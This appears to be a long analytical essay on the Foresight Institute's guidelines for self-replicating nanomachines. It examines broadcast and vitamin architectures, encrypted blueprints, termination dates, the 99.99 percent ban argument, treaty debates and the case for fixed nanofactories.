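Martine Rothblatt, a lawyer and entrepreneur, complained in 2006 that the drafters thought self-replication unnecessary and unlikely, yet devoted nearly half of the guidelines to it. Her estimate is right for version 4, where 12 of the 27 scorecard items mention self-replication. The emphasis is easier to defend than she allowed, because an unlikely danger may deserve many rules if it is the worst one. But the scorecards have only a few lines on weapons that don't copy themselves, which Drexler by then considered the more pressing problem.

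### Version 6 and deliberate abuse

Jacobstein wrote a fifth version in 2005, after comments from Joy, Kurzweil, Freitas, Rothblatt and others, and revised it substantially for version 6 in April 2006, where he restated the rule on replicators in terms of autonomy. James Lewis, who maintained Foresight's website, quotes the new wording, which says that manufacturing should use "inherently safe system designs requiring no autonomous replication" (Lewis 2009). Jacobstein now called replicators that depend on outside instructions or materials "non autonomous", and suggested that responsible organisations might legitimately use them in medicine, environmental monitoring and some security work.

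The drafters tightened the rule and then relaxed it. They banned replication in the wild in 2000, ruled out all self-replicating machines in manufacturing in 2004, and allowed dependent ones again in 2006. The medical exception is the most surprising part. Two years earlier, Freitas and Merkle had argued that devices used inside the body should not copy themselves at all, because a factory could make simpler and better ones. They doubted that the U.S. Food and Drug Administration would ever approve a nonbiological device that could replicate in a patient.

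Version 6 also treated deliberate abuse as a much more serious threat. Jacobstein wrote that a determined and sophisticated group of terrorists could, "with considerable difficulty", engineer replicators that would spread in the natural environment, perhaps as a weapon of mass destruction. He admitted that such a group could get around most guidelines and built-in controls, so he proposed layers of protection. Freitas and Merkle had catalogued 137 design properties of replicators, and Jacobstein treated each as a point where engineers could add a safety feature or a way to shut the machine down. He also wanted an "immune system" that would detect and disable hostile replicators. Version 4 had already recommended that regulators sponsor research on this, but in version 6 it became a main part of the strategy.

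Joy had objected that such a shield might attack the biosphere. Jacobstein granted that sophisticated attackers could turn an immune system against itself, much as autoimmune disease does, but replied that immune systems have persisted through evolution anyway because they are useful. The reply is weaker than it looks, because a species can survive losing some animals to autoimmune disease, whereas a planetary shield that attacked the biosphere could harm every species at once.

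### Gene splicing as the model

The drafters cited the recombinant DNA guidelines as their main evidence that voluntary rules could work. After biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another, they paused some experiments and met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 to discuss safety. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued the guidelines the next year. In every published version of the Foresight Guidelines, the drafters pointed out that privately funded researchers kept submitting their experiments for review although they did not have to. Jacobstein told his Stanford audience that the NIH later relaxed the rules because researchers had at first been too conservative.

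This was a success, but three differences make it a doubtful model. The first is that NIH required the researchers it funded to follow its rules, so privately funded researchers were volunteering to follow a system that was already compulsory for many of their colleagues. Foresight had no grants to withhold. In the June 2000 announcement, James Von Ehr, the head of Zyvex, urged funding agencies, including military ones, to require a pledge to follow the guidelines before they paid for advanced nanotechnology.

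Lewis pointed out the second difference in 2009. Biologists at Asilomar had a working technology and needed to show that they could use it safely, whereas self-replicating nanotechnology was still decades off. He wrote that none of the research of the following decade was held up by a lack of rules on how to stop replicators from escaping.

The third difference is that the NIH could relax its guidelines because laboratories had done thousands of experiments without the feared accidents. Dyson thought the Foresight rules "a bit too cautious" but expected that people could loosen them in the same way as they gained experience. Without replicators, though, there is no experience to learn from. It is also hard to say how much the biologists' rules achieved, because the feared organisms may never have been very dangerous.

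The Foresight drafters wrote that the voluntary Guidelines should eventually become specific enough to serve as the basis for enforceable law. They listed laboratory certification, random inspections, peer pressure, insurance requirements and stiff penalties as possible tools. They expected unpredictable inspections with swift consequences to deter people, even if enforcement was imperfect. They worried that overly strict rules would drive research underground.

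### The refusal to endorse a treaty

Version 3.7 raised the same worry about international law, warning that adding molecular nanotechnology to the existing weapons treaties might put only the United States and other rule-following nations at a disadvantage. Its drafters saw reasonable arguments on both sides and declined, as a group, to endorse any treaty initiative.

For version 4, Reynolds supplied an analysis by his law students, who found that nanotechnology weapons might fall outside the existing arms control treaties. The drafters still opposed putting the whole technology under a weapons treaty, because they considered nanotechnology a way of making things, more like chemistry than chemical weapons. They accepted that treaties might be suitable for particular applications. In version 6, Jacobstein went a little further and suggested that better sensors might make treaties easier to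 verify, at least where the inspectors had more advanced technology than the people they inspected.

In version 3.7, the drafters suggested that moral repugnance may have held back the development and use of biological weapons, although they are fairly easy to make. In version 6, they cited the treaty against these weapons as a failure, because states violated it on a massive scale from the beginning. Both statements can be true, since few states have used biological weapons but the Soviet Union made them in quantity. Jacobstein contrasted biological weapons with nuclear weapons, where controls have partly worked because the raw materials are scarce. Molecular manufacturing would mostly need carbon, which is abundant.

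Rothblatt proposed a treaty that would have given an international organisation the exclusive worldwide right to produce self-replicators. Member states would have had to prosecute anyone who infringed that right and screen customers for signs of misuse. The treaty would have provided a way to enforce the norm, but it would have given up the norm's clearest rule by allowing some replication in open environments, which the Foresight drafters had forbidden from the start.

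### The 99.99 percent argument

The best-known argument in the Guidelines concerns bans. According to version 3.7, a ban that was 100 percent effective could in theory avoid the risks of nanotechnology, but one that was 99.99 percent effective "would" lead to development and deployment by the 0.01 percent who ignored it. Version 4 and later versions replace "would" with "could", which is more accurate because the conclusion depends on several assumptions that the drafters did not state.

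They did not say what the percentage counts. If it is the share of attempts that a ban stops, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts gets through is

P = 1 − 0.9999ⁿ

If each attempt to break a ban has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 1 percent for 100 attempts and about 63 percent for 10,000. A ban that effective would fail only if a great many people tried to break it, and few groups would have the money and skill to try.

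The percentage may instead refer to laboratories, in which case the argument assumes that the last one can succeed alone. Suppose that 10,000 laboratories, publishing freely, would need ten years to develop a free-ranging replicator, or 100,000 laboratory-years of work. If 99 percent of that work was duplication or dead ends, a single secret laboratory would still need 1,000 years. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a technology that needs a whole scientific field is hard to develop in secret. A free-ranging replicator seems to be such a technology, because it would have to combine the five abilities that the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology listed.

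The last few might succeed in two cases. In the first, a government breaks the ban and can pay for thousands of laboratories of its own, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. In the second, lawful research has already done most of the work. If companies everywhere were making dependent replicators, an evader would only have to remove the dependence. Jacobstein's terrorists in version 6 are close to this case. The argument is therefore weak against an early ban on the whole field and stronger against a late ban on its last step.

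The drafters also assumed in this passage that nobody could stop the evader's machine once it was loose, though elsewhere they called for defences that would do so. If those defences work, a replicator built despite a ban would be a serious incident but would not destroy the biosphere. If they don't work, voluntary guidelines have the same weakness as a ban, because a code that 99.99 percent of developers follow still leaves 0.01 percent who don't.

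The drafters' preference for guidelines over a ban also depended on the claim that a ban would stop the responsible people who would otherwise build the defences. This is a good argument against Joy's proposal to give up the whole field, but a much weaker one against a treaty that forbids only free-ranging replicators, which is roughly what Freitas had proposed in his moratorium. From 2004 the drafters held that manufacturing did not need replicators, so a country that signed such a treaty would give up no factories and few useful products. None of the three versions of the guidelines discusses such a treaty.

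Kurzweil gave the best reason to hesitate over a ban on all replicators. Lewis reports that he thought any immune system able to protect the world from hostile replicators would itself have to replicate. A treaty banning every kind of replicator would then ban the defence too. Jacobstein's non-autonomous replicators offer a way out, since a treaty could permit machines that copy themselves only while people supply them. But nobody has shown that these machines could multiply fast enough to catch autonomous ones.

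## Machines that stop without outside instructions, parts or fuel

Engineers can make a replicator depend on people by leaving out something it needs. In the broadcast architecture, they leave out the plans, so the machine acts only on instructions from a central computer. In the vitamin architecture, they leave out the ability to make some part, material or fuel that does not occur in nature. Freitas and Merkle recommended using both. The Foresight drafters also listed internal safeguards, such as an encrypted plan or a termination date. A machine with only internal safeguards would still be an autonomous replicator under version 6 of the Guidelines, because it would carry everything it needs to copy itself.

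### The broadcast architecture

The best-known early designers gave each replicator its own plans. The mathematician John von Neumann did so in his theory of self-reproducing machines, as did Drexler in *Engines of Creation* and the engineers who designed a self-copying lunar factory for NASA in 1980. Freitas and Merkle pointed out that a machine can replicate without having its own plans. They quote the NASA study, in which workers on Earth could run the lunar factory by remote control and send it the information it needed to copy itself. The engineers also considered a compromise in which a computer on the Moon would do the routine work while people supervised.

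Earlier theorists had worked out parts of the idea. Freitas and Merkle credit Richard Laing, who noted that designers could simplify the structure of artificial organisms by using more signals or more complex ones. Drexler applied the principle to molecular machines in *Nanosystems* (1992) and proposed sending instructions as pressure changes in the surrounding fluid.

Merkle reached the same design in two steps, according to Freitas and Merkle. He first gave each assembler a computer and enough memory to hold its part of the broadcast until the next repeat. By the end of 1992 he had moved all the computing into a large machine outside. He called the remaining molecular constructors "gutless wonders", barely able to carry out an instruction such as "move your arm one nanometer to the left".

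A constructor has many moving parts but receives only one signal, so each pulse must select the part it moves. Drexler gave the parts different pressure ranges, 20 in all. Freitas and Merkle describe a later design by Merkle that uses only two. Pulses in one range turn notched bands that select which ratchets are active, and pulses in the other range drive the active ratchets. This takes more pulses, but a designer can add parts without raising the pressure.

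Freitas and Merkle developed the idea furthest in a design of their own, which nobody has built. It is a sealed diamond box with two arms inside, floating in a liquid with many others like it. The boxes would copy themselves as follows:

1. A computer outside the liquid stores the plan and works out every arm movement needed to build one copy.
2. The computer converts the movements into pressure pulses of between 1 and 3 atmospheres and sends them through the liquid.
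3. In every box, the pulses push a piston, which moves a chain past a row of tiny winches that drive the arms. Pulses between 2 and 3 atmospheres step the chain forward and power each winch in turn. Pulses between 1 and 2 step it backward without powering anything. Pulses across the whole range work the same winch repeatedly.
4. All the boxes make the same movement at the same moment and store none of the instructions.
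5. Each box finishes a copy whose piston is locked. A slow pulse up to 4 atmospheres unlocks it, and the old and new boxes start the next round together.

One round takes about a million seconds (eleven and a half days), a thousand times as long as Drexler allowed for his replicator. Each box would weigh about 4 × 10^-15 kilograms, so making a kilogram of them would take 48 doublings, or about eighteen months.

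Freitas and Merkle claim three advantages for the broadcast architecture. The part that copies itself can be smaller and simpler, because it needs no memory for the plan and almost no machinery for decoding it. People can quickly switch all the constructors to a new product by changing the broadcast. And the system is "inherently safe", a term they use for replicators that by design cannot survive mutation, evolve, or compete with living things for resources. They say this is clearest when the central computer is large and under direct human control.

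Keeping the central computer separate from the constructors matters more than Freitas and Merkle suggest. They compare the broadcast architecture to a living cell, in which the nucleus sends out messenger RNA and up to ten million ribosomes build proteins from it. They note that blocking the messages stops the ribosomes. In one experiment, a molecule that blocked a single message cut production of its protein by 98 percent. But the cell as a whole carries its own plans and copies itself without help. If engineers put a tiny central computer in the same package as its constructors, the package would be an autonomous replicator, even though it used broadcast instructions internally. Freitas and Merkle accept this point when they attribute the safety to the replicator's physical separation from some vital resource.

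If the instructions stay outside the machines, copying stops when the transmission does. In Freitas and Merkle's design, the machines also stop operating, because the pulses supply their power as well as their instructions. Merkle's 1992 version took its energy from fuel in the liquid, so with an added memory it could keep running without a transmitter until the fuel ran out. The later design would need a new source of power as well as a memory. Copying would take a lot of energy, roughly 1,000 to 4,000 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of assemblers, based on Freitas and Merkle's figures.

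Memory is the smaller obstacle. Freitas and Merkle estimate that about 50 million bits, or six megabytes, would describe their assembler. Sitaker (2016), in *Approaches to limiting self-replication*, remarks that saving space on the program may seem quaint when a cheap hobbyist's computer has a gigabyte of memory, but that molecular machines might be too small to carry even hundreds of thousands of bits. A gigabyte would hold this plan 160 times. His caution seems excessive for a device of this size. DNA stores a bit in about 30 atoms. At that density, the plan would take up less than 1 percent of the assembler's 2 × 10^11 atoms. The machinery to read the memory and drive the arms from it would be harder to add.

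A thief could also take over the transmitter's role. The pulses travel through the liquid, so anyone with a good pressure sensor could record one eleven-day round and play it back to stolen constructors. The Guidelines recommended encrypting instruction sets, but a "gutless wonder" has no computer to decrypt instructions or check who sent them. To make constructors reject a stranger's broadcast, designers must put back some of the complexity that the architecture removed.

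### The vitamin architecture

Freitas and Merkle use the term "vitamin part" for a part that a replicator needs for a complete copy but cannot make. The name comes from nutrition, because people need several compounds that they cannot make and must get from food. Some parasitic microbes also get nearly all their amino acids and fats from their hosts.

Suppose that each copy of a device needs one such part, and that a laboratory has one device and 1,000 parts. Each device makes one copy per round, so after nine rounds there are 512 devices and 489 parts left. The tenth round runs out of parts before every device has made a copy, and the population stops at 1,001. If each round takes 1,000 seconds, as Drexler assumed, this happens in under three hours, but faster or slower devices would reach the same total. A stock of a million parts would allow about twenty doublings. If the laboratory instead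 hands out ten parts a day, the population soon grows by ten a day, however many devices there are.

Withholding a part stops copying but does not stop the existing devices from working. In the diamond-box design, each new box needs 30 atoms each of silicon and tin for its tool tips, which the old box imports in about a dozen specially made molecules. Products made only of carbon and hydrogen need neither element. An operator could therefore let the boxes multiply to the number required, flush the special molecules out of the liquid and keep manufacturing with a fixed population. Withholding an artificial fuel stops operation as well as copying, because a machine uses fuel in everything it does.

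In the silicon and tin example, a kilogram of boxes would contain only about two micrograms of the two elements, so one gram would be enough for about 500 tonnes of boxes. An operator who relied on the vitamin to limit growth would have to guard the supply carefully and account for losses far too small for ordinary stock-keeping to detect.

Biologists have used the same principle in living replicators. Freitas and Merkle describe gut bacteria from which genetic engineers removed a gene for making thymidine, a building block of DNA. The bacteria live in the gut, where thymidine is available, and die within 72 hours outside it. But thymidine occurs naturally, so needing it confines the bacteria only to places that contain it. The artificial vitamins in the Guidelines avoid this problem, and Freitas and Merkle report a similar safeguard for artificial cells.

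The vitamin must also be hard to replace. The 1980 NASA study imagined an industrial robot that replicates by putting fuses into other robots that are complete except for a fuse. Without fuses the robots do nothing, but anybody can buy a fuse or bridge the gap with a piece of wire. A good vitamin would be difficult to synthesise and would fit the machine so exactly that nothing common could replace it. Acetylene, the feedstock Freitas and Merkle chose, meets only half of this standard. They chose simple hydrocarbons so that assemblers would not compete with living things for carbon. An escaped assembler would find little acetylene in a forest, but a person could buy it from any supplier of welding gas.

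Sitaker proposes machines that cannot copy themselves without a person's help, such as shoveling in the raw material, carrying finished parts from one machine to another, or installing the last component. He also suggests two types of robot that can each build only the other type. Their numbers can grow exponentially only when both types, both programs and all the raw materials are in the same place.

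### Encrypted plans and evolution

A machine that carries its own plan needs a different kind of protection, because copying errors might give it new abilities. Freitas and Merkle cite three conditions under which natural selection can act on replicators: they multiply, their offspring resemble them, and copying is sometimes inexact. A replicator meets the first two by definition, so the designer has to prevent copying errors.

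The encrypted blueprint in the Guidelines would make every copying error fatal. The National Research Council's *Build a Synthetic Self-Replicator* (2005) gives the measured error rate in bacteria as one nucleotide, or letter of DNA, in 10^9. Suppose that a machine has a plan of 10^8 bits and makes one error per 10^9 bits copied. The chance that a copy of the plan contains at least one error is

P = 1 − (1 − 10^-9)^(10^8) ≈ 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.095

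or about 10 percent. In a million copies there would be about 95,000 altered plans. With an encrypted plan, all 95,000 machines would be sterile, though they might otherwise work, since their parents built them from correct plans. The cost is modest. Each round multiplies the fertile population by about 1.9 instead of 2, so growth that would have taken 40 rounds takes 43.

The drafters' scheme needs a cipher that mixes the entire plan, so that every decoded bit depends on every stored bit. Ordinary encryption does not do this. The standard cipher, AES, works on blocks of 128 bits, so a plan of 10^8 bits has about 780,000 blocks. In cipher block chaining, a common mode, one wrong bit garbles its own block and flips one bit of the next, and the rest of the plan decodes correctly. In counter mode, a wrong bit changes only the same bit of the decoded plan, so the mutation passes through as if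 there were no encryption.

An integrity check is simpler. The machine computes a short number from its whole plan, compares it with a stored value, and does not build if they differ. Freitas and Merkle suggest using such a checksum as an activation key, and a machine that fails the test might mark itself for disposal or self-destruct. The number must be long enough to make chance matches rare. With a well-mixed 32-bit number, about one altered plan in four billion would match by chance. A trillion copies are expected to include 10^11 altered plans, so about 23 would pass. With 256 bits, a chance match is too unlikely to matter.

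Both methods protect only the information in the plan. Phoenix pointed out that a badly made robot arm might tend to build arms with the same defect, even though the blueprint never changed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known mainly for his work on the dangers of AI, compared this to prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold in the same way. If such defects exist, no cipher can detect them. They could also affect the checker, and one that accepted everything would leave all its descendants unprotected. Broadcast constructors have no onboard plan to mutate, but their arms could inherit the same kind of defects.

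Even without encryption, a random defect would be unlikely to improve a machine. Living things descend from organisms that survived small changes, so they tolerate small changes too. Engineered machines don't have this history, and most have many parts that fail if one dimension is wrong. Freitas and Merkle quote Drexler's conclusion that building a replicator from nanomachinery does not mean building one that can evolve, which would be "a distinct and challenging goal". Von Neumann designed his theoretical replicator to withstand some mutations because he wanted to explain how machines could become more complex.

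But engineers usually try to make their products tolerate faults, which would make a replicator less safe. Yudkowsky warned that "Error tolerance is the root of all evolvability." He thought that even a thermostat-like control loop might hide enough errors for variants to survive, and he recommended auditing a design to see whether any probable mutation leads to another working machine. Nobody could complete such an audit for a machine that does not exist yet, so the brittleness of mechanical replicators remains a reasonable but unverified expectation.

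Encrypting the blueprint therefore hinders evolution but does not stop the machine from operating or copying itself. A free-ranging replicator with a perfectly encrypted plan would destroy the biosphere as quickly as one with an unencrypted plan. The encryption also does not keep the plan secret, because the machine must contain the key to decode it, and someone able to take the machine apart could find that key.

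### Termination dates and split control

A termination date should stop both copying and operation, but how much it limits growth depends on how the designer sets it. If every machine stops at the same moment, the population can double only as many times as the remaining period allows, so the same date could strictly limit a slow-copying design and be useless against a fast one. A year allows the diamond boxes 31 full rounds of copying, which turns one box into about eight milligrams of boxes. Drexler's much faster machine would complete 86 doublings in a single day, and if nothing else limited it, its copies would weigh about 1.5 million tonnes.

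A limit on each machine's age may not stop the population from growing. A machine that makes one copy and then stops working only replaces itself, but if each machine makes two copies in succession first, the population grows by about 62 percent per round. In Merkle's "replicating brick" design of the 1990s, the parent breaks its own seal and stops working when it releases two offspring, yet the number of machines doubles each time. An age limit prevents growth only if it is shorter than the time a machine needs to make two copies.

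A termination date also depends on a clock, which could fail or be disabled by an error. If copies inherited the broken clock, they would outlive the others and come to dominate. Freitas and Merkle report limited success with a similar safeguard in crops, "terminator" genes that were supposed to keep modified plants from passing their genes to neighbouring crops. A later scheme for tobacco used one gene that prevents seeds from germinating and a second that suppresses the first. The plants breed normally among themselves, but crossing them with ordinary tobacco separates the two genes and the seeds do not grow. However, a seed would survive if a mutation had disabled the first gene.

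A machine that stops when a signal ends is safer than one that stops on command, because a command may fail to arrive. Freitas and Merkle quote the rules of BattleBots, a televised contest between armed robots. The rules required each robot's motors and weapons to shut down within one second of losing the remote control signal, and its autonomous functions to stay off until an operator enabled them. A molecular machine that worked this way would stop safely if its transmitter broke. It would be less reliable, though, since a medical device might stop whenever its patient walked out of range.

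Split control, which routes control signals through the whole device, addresses the narrower danger that an arm might keep working after it breaks off or somebody removes it. The single chain that drives every winch in the diamond box would prevent this. Split control does not stop an intact machine from copying itself. To defeat it, someone would have to fit a detached part with its own controller.

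### The 137 design properties

All of these safeguards belong to a much larger set of design choices. Freitas and Merkle grouped their 137 design properties under 12 headings, including control, energy supply and evolvability. They estimated that the combinations define more than 10^70 possible subclasses of replicator, which implies an average of a little over three options per property. These figures are only rough, because many of the properties depend on one another.

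The list helps a designer see which choices affect safety, such as the number of vitamin parts (those the machine cannot make itself) and whether the machine stores its own instructions. Freitas and Merkle also warn against energy flexibility, since a machine that can run on chemicals, light or sound will work in more places. They prefer a single centre of control, although local control is usually more robust, and they want different kinds of replicator to be unable to exchange plans the way bacteria exchange genes. Merkle had recommended in 1989 that designers leave out sexual reproduction for the same reason.

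They argued that dozens of safeguards together could make malfunction as unlikely as the designer wished. This holds if the safeguards fail independently. If five of them each failed in one copy in a thousand, all five would fail together in one copy in 10^15, and the chance of this happening in at least one of a trillion copies would be about one in a thousand. But real safeguards often share a weakness. A contaminated batch of feedstock, a flawed tool that makes parts for several safeguards, or one mistaken assumption about chemistry could defeat three of them at once. Nobody can estimate how likely such shared failures are without building and testing the machines.

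### Accidents and deliberate redesign

The safeguards look very different when somebody is trying to defeat them.

| Safeguard | What it stops | Accident that could defeat it | Deliberate act that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast instructions | Copying; also operation if the signal carries the power | The machine gains a full plan and a reader by chance | Adding memory, or capturing the transmitter |
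| Vitamin part | Copying | A natural substance happens to fit | Making the part, or redesigning the machine to use a common material |
| Artificial fuel | Copying and operation | A natural fuel happens to work | Making the fuel, or changing the power supply |
| Encrypted plan with integrity check | Evolution | A defect spreads outside the plan or breaks the checker | Editing the plan with the key |
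| Termination date | Copying and operation after the date | The clock fails | Removing or resetting the clock |
| Split control | Operation of detached parts | A broken piece keeps a complete control path | Giving the part its own controller |

An accident could turn a broadcast constructor into an autonomous replicator only by adding about 50 million correct bits, a mechanism to read them and a new source of power, which is extremely improbable. An engineer with access to the central computer already has those bits in a file and needs to design only the reader and the power supply. The engineer can also remove every safeguard in a single redesign, so the low probability of all the safeguards failing by accident offers no protection against deliberate changes.

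Version 3.7 of the Foresight Institute's *Foresight Guidelines* is intended to cover most of the risks of normal development and use, but only to reduce the risks of abuse "as much as possible". Freitas (2006), in *Molecular Manufacturing*, conceded that a safe version of a technology does not rule out a dangerous one. The laws of physics permit both kites and intercontinental missiles, for example. He considered accidents the smaller problem, since companies want reliable products and fear lawsuits. That is true of most products, but it offers little reassurance about an accident so large that no courts would survive it.

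The safeguards would still hamper some malicious people. A thief who stole a flask of diamond boxes but not the design would need a transmitter, a recording of the broadcast, the vitamin, a supply of acetylene and enough electricity for every kilogram produced. Investigators could trace several of these, and shutting down the transmitter would stop the copying. The thief could do a great deal of harm with what the boxes had already made, but the machines would not spread on their own.

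Commercial pressure could remove this dependence without anyone intending harm. Merkle expected early assemblers to rely almost completely on compounds supplied from outside, and later ones to make whatever they could make more cheaply themselves. Each change might be sensible, but together they would leave people with fewer inputs to withhold. Sitaker notes a similar conflict over human labour. He thinks gathering raw materials is the step most likely to damage things nearby, and therefore the most desirable one to automate. A rule against autonomous replicators would have to specify which inputs must always come from people, because designers would otherwise have good reasons to remove the need for them one at a time.

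The skill needed for a redesign protects the public only until somebody shares the result. Freitas quotes the journalist Clive Thompson, who reported that skilled virus writers often publish their code without spreading it themselves, and teenagers who barely understand it set it loose. Thompson visited an Austrian programmer who had put a free program online that generated malicious software to order, with a notice that spreading the results was illegal. If an expert published plans for a replicator that needed no broadcast and no vitamin, anyone with a general-purpose assembler could build it. Freitas expected a few people to ignore the ban he proposed, so he also wanted monitoring and defences.

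## Fixed factories in place of free-standing replicators

In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (June 2004), Phoenix and Drexler argued that manufacturers would not want a machine that needed built-in safeguards to stop it copying itself. They favoured the nanofactory, a desktop-scale box in which molecular machines fastened in place build products from purified chemicals. Drexler had already outlined such a factory in *Nanosystems* in 1992, and he wrote in 2004 that researchers had begun discarding the idea of small self-replicating systems more than a decade earlier.

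### The argument

Phoenix and Drexler's case has five steps:

1. A free-ranging replicator must carry its own plans and a computer to read them, move about, and turn mixed natural materials into usable chemicals and energy.
2. Each of these abilities takes extra machinery, which somebody must design and which the machine must rebuild in every copy.
3. A factory that receives pure feedstock, power and instructions from outside needs none of that machinery.
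4. A factory can therefore make the same products with less machinery and a simpler design.
5. Nobody who wants the products has a reason to build the replicator.

Drexler's 1986 estimates suggest how much extra machinery a free-standing replicator might need. One of his replicators would contain enough atoms for about 150 basic assemblers, and it still could not have fed itself outdoors. A factory made from the same number of atoms would have fewer than 150 assemblers, because some of the atoms would go into conveyors and supports.

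The factory makes products more efficiently than the replicator, but it would probably copy itself more slowly. Drexler estimated in 1992 that his factory would take about an hour to make its own weight. He had estimated that his 1986 replicator would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, and Freitas estimated 100 seconds for his smallest one. These rough estimates rest on different assumptions, but a tiny machine has far less to build. Someone who wanted as many copies as possible, as fast as possible, might still prefer the replicator.

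### Convergent assembly

The factory has to turn molecules into objects that people can hold. In early proposals, swarms of free assemblers would have done this, which Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's *Gray Goo Is A Small Issue* (2003) compared to termites building a mound. In a factory, this would be done by convergent assembly, in which machines join small parts into larger ones and pass them to larger machines, which do the same. Drexler's example was a car made of a thousand pieces, each made of a thousand smaller pieces, and so on down. Ten levels would be enough to get from molecules to the car.

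Merkle published a simpler scheme in 1997, in which every part consists of eight parts half its size. In Freitas and Merkle's timing example, the final module takes 100 seconds to assemble an object one metre across. A module half the size moves its parts half as far, so it finishes in half the time.

| Size of part made | Modules | Time per part | Parts made in 100 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 1 | 100 s | 1 |
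| 0.5 m | 4 | 50 s | 8 |
| 0.25 m | 16 | 25 s | 64 |
| 0.125 m | 64 | 12.5 s | 512 |

Each stage makes exactly what the next one needs, so no stage delays the others. About 30 stages lead from one-nanometre blocks to a one-metre product. The factory would be about 4 metres long and occupy 16 cubic metres. Since it produces a cubic metre every 100 seconds, it could build its own volume in about half an hour. This assumes the smallest machines handle a block every 100 nanoseconds, which is ten times as fast as Drexler's arm. If they were a thousand times slower, the factory would need about 19 days.

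Freitas and Merkle describe a desktop factory from *Nanosystems* that weighs about a kilogram and has ten stages. In the early stages, specialised mills each repeat a single operation to make blocks about a thousandth of a millimetre across. Programmable arms then assemble the blocks into products of up to a kilogram, one every hour.

The bottom stage of Merkle's factory alone would need about 3 × 10^17 modules (4^29). Nobody could build them one at a time, for the reasons given in the throughput calculation. Doubling a single module 58 times would produce that many, so the factory still depends on exponential growth.

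### Copying with outside help

Phoenix and Drexler called a system autoproductive if it can produce another like itself, but only with substantial outside help. An existing example is the 3D printer from RepRap, a project the engineer Adrian Bowyer started in 2005. The printer makes all of its own plastic parts, but people have to supply everything else and assemble the new printer. A nanofactory would also be autoproductive, because people would have to provide its feedstock, power and instructions.

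None of the machines inside the factory could copy itself. An arm pulled out of the factory would be as inert as a light bulb out of its socket, according to the Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology Pioneer Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004). The early machines used during development would also be tools that cannot work alone, according to the Institute of Physics's *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths*.

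The factory as a whole is harder to classify. Under the definition in version 6 of the Guidelines, a factory that could make all of its own parts would become an autonomous replicator once somebody saved its design file in its memory. It would still need feedstock and could not leave the desk, so it would pose no risk of gray goo. But a rule based on that definition would permit or forbid the same factory depending on where its design file was stored.

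### A norm that seemed to cost nothing

Joy had asked researchers to give up a whole field, and the first Guidelines asked developers to add safeguards to their replicators. The factory argument made compliance seem to require no sacrifice, because the forbidden machine was now one that no company had a commercial reason to build. Phoenix and Drexler could recommend that governments prohibit it without threatening anyone's business. Jacobstein rewrote the Guidelines along these lines the same year.

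The argument is strong against accidents, because a nanofactory cannot move, feed itself or survive outdoors, and a malfunction would not give it those abilities. The only safeguard it offers against deliberate construction is the lack of a motive. Phoenix and Drexler conceded this, writing that people could build dangerous replicators "with great difficulty and little incentive". Freitas objected that somebody may build a machine even if it is "undesirable, inefficient and unnecessary", so he also wanted a legal ban. Phoenix also came to think it likely that someone would eventually try to make gray goo, according to GiveWell's *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014* (2014), the charity evaluator's notes on an interview for Open Philanthropy.

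There may also be more commercial incentive to build free-standing replicators than Phoenix and Drexler allowed. Companies already pay for living replicators that work in the open. Freitas quotes an account of bacteria that eat spilled oil, which the US Environmental Protection Agency tested on a large scale in 1988. The agency reported that they cleaned soil and water at about a fifth of the cost of earlier methods. The bacteria are useful because they feed themselves and multiply where the oil is. A machine that did the same for another pollutant would have customers, and a factory would have to make and deliver every unit to compete with it.

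Factory owners would also have reasons to reduce their dependence on outside supplies. Bioethics Today's *Be Careful What You Wish For* predicts that a nanofactory's most valuable product will be another nanofactory, followed by a system that makes its feedstock from cheap materials and a machine that turns sand into solar cells. A household that used these machines to save money would remove two of the factory's outside dependencies, feedstock and power, though the result would still be a long way from gray goo.

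The efficiency claim also compares two machines that exist only on paper. In 2003, Phoenix worked out a nanofactory's power needs, joints and resistance to radiation damage, and concluded that it should be able to duplicate itself. *The physical basis of high-throughput atomically precise manufacturing* (Drexler, 2013) still relied on computer models to restate the case for non-biological factories. The one industry that makes complex molecules to order and can choose between the two approaches mostly uses replicators. Eli Lilly began using engineered bacteria to make human insulin in 1982, and drug companies still grow proteins mostly in living cells, although chemists can extract the cell's machinery and run it without the cell. The comparison is imperfect, because evolution supplied the cells, while engineers starting from nothing would have to design a replicator's extra abilities. But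 the bacteria show that the simplest machine is not always the cheapest way to manufacture.

### What the factories make

Phoenix and Drexler worried more about weapons that don't copy themselves than about replicators, and they did not claim that nanofactories would make the world safe. Phoenix adds in *Worse Than Gray Goo* (The Kurzweil Library) that non-replicating weapons would be faster and easier to control than gray goo, and so easier to justify using. The examples he gave GiveWell included mosquito-like machines that deliver a deadly substance.

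The factories would also multiply, but only when people directed them to. Phoenix pointed out that a factory able to copy itself in a day could yield a billion factories in a month, since 30 doublings give about 1.07 billion. The supply of materials and energy would limit this growth. A billion one-kilogram factories would need at least a million tonnes of purified feedstock. If building them took Drexler's figure of 100 megajoules per kilogram, all from the grid, the last day's doubling would take about 0.6 terawatts, roughly a sixth of the world's electricity. With one doubling an hour, as in the *Nanosystems* design, the last hour would take about four times the output of all the world's power stations. A government could probably supply the slower programme but could not supply the faster one.

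Even the slower rate could upset the balance between countries. Phoenix expected attack to be much easier than defence. A country with a sufficient lead might gain a decisive advantage, and its rivals might strike before that happened. Treder (2005), in *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology*, warned that nuclear deterrence and economic ties between nations might soon stop preventing a world war. These predictions and the claim that factories are safe both depend on technology that is still hypothetical, and on the same assumptions about speed and cost.

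### The restricted nanofactory

Phoenix and Treder (2003), in *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology*, had already suggested that the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's answer to both black markets and weapons should be a personal nanofactory, about the size of a microwave oven, that can build only approved designs. They wanted it to be widely available because a second, independent project to develop a nanofactory would be easier and more dangerous than the first, and they hoped that cheap access would remove most of the reason to start one.

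A factory with a fixed set of designs would be simple but not very useful, and an owner might take it apart and reprogram it. They preferred a factory that works like this:

1. The owner selects a design, and the factory sends a request to a central controller.
2. The controller checks the conditions attached to the design. A medical tool might need a doctor's request, and a commercial product might need a payment.
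3. The controller sends the design with a cryptographic signature, and the factory builds nothing that lacks a valid one.
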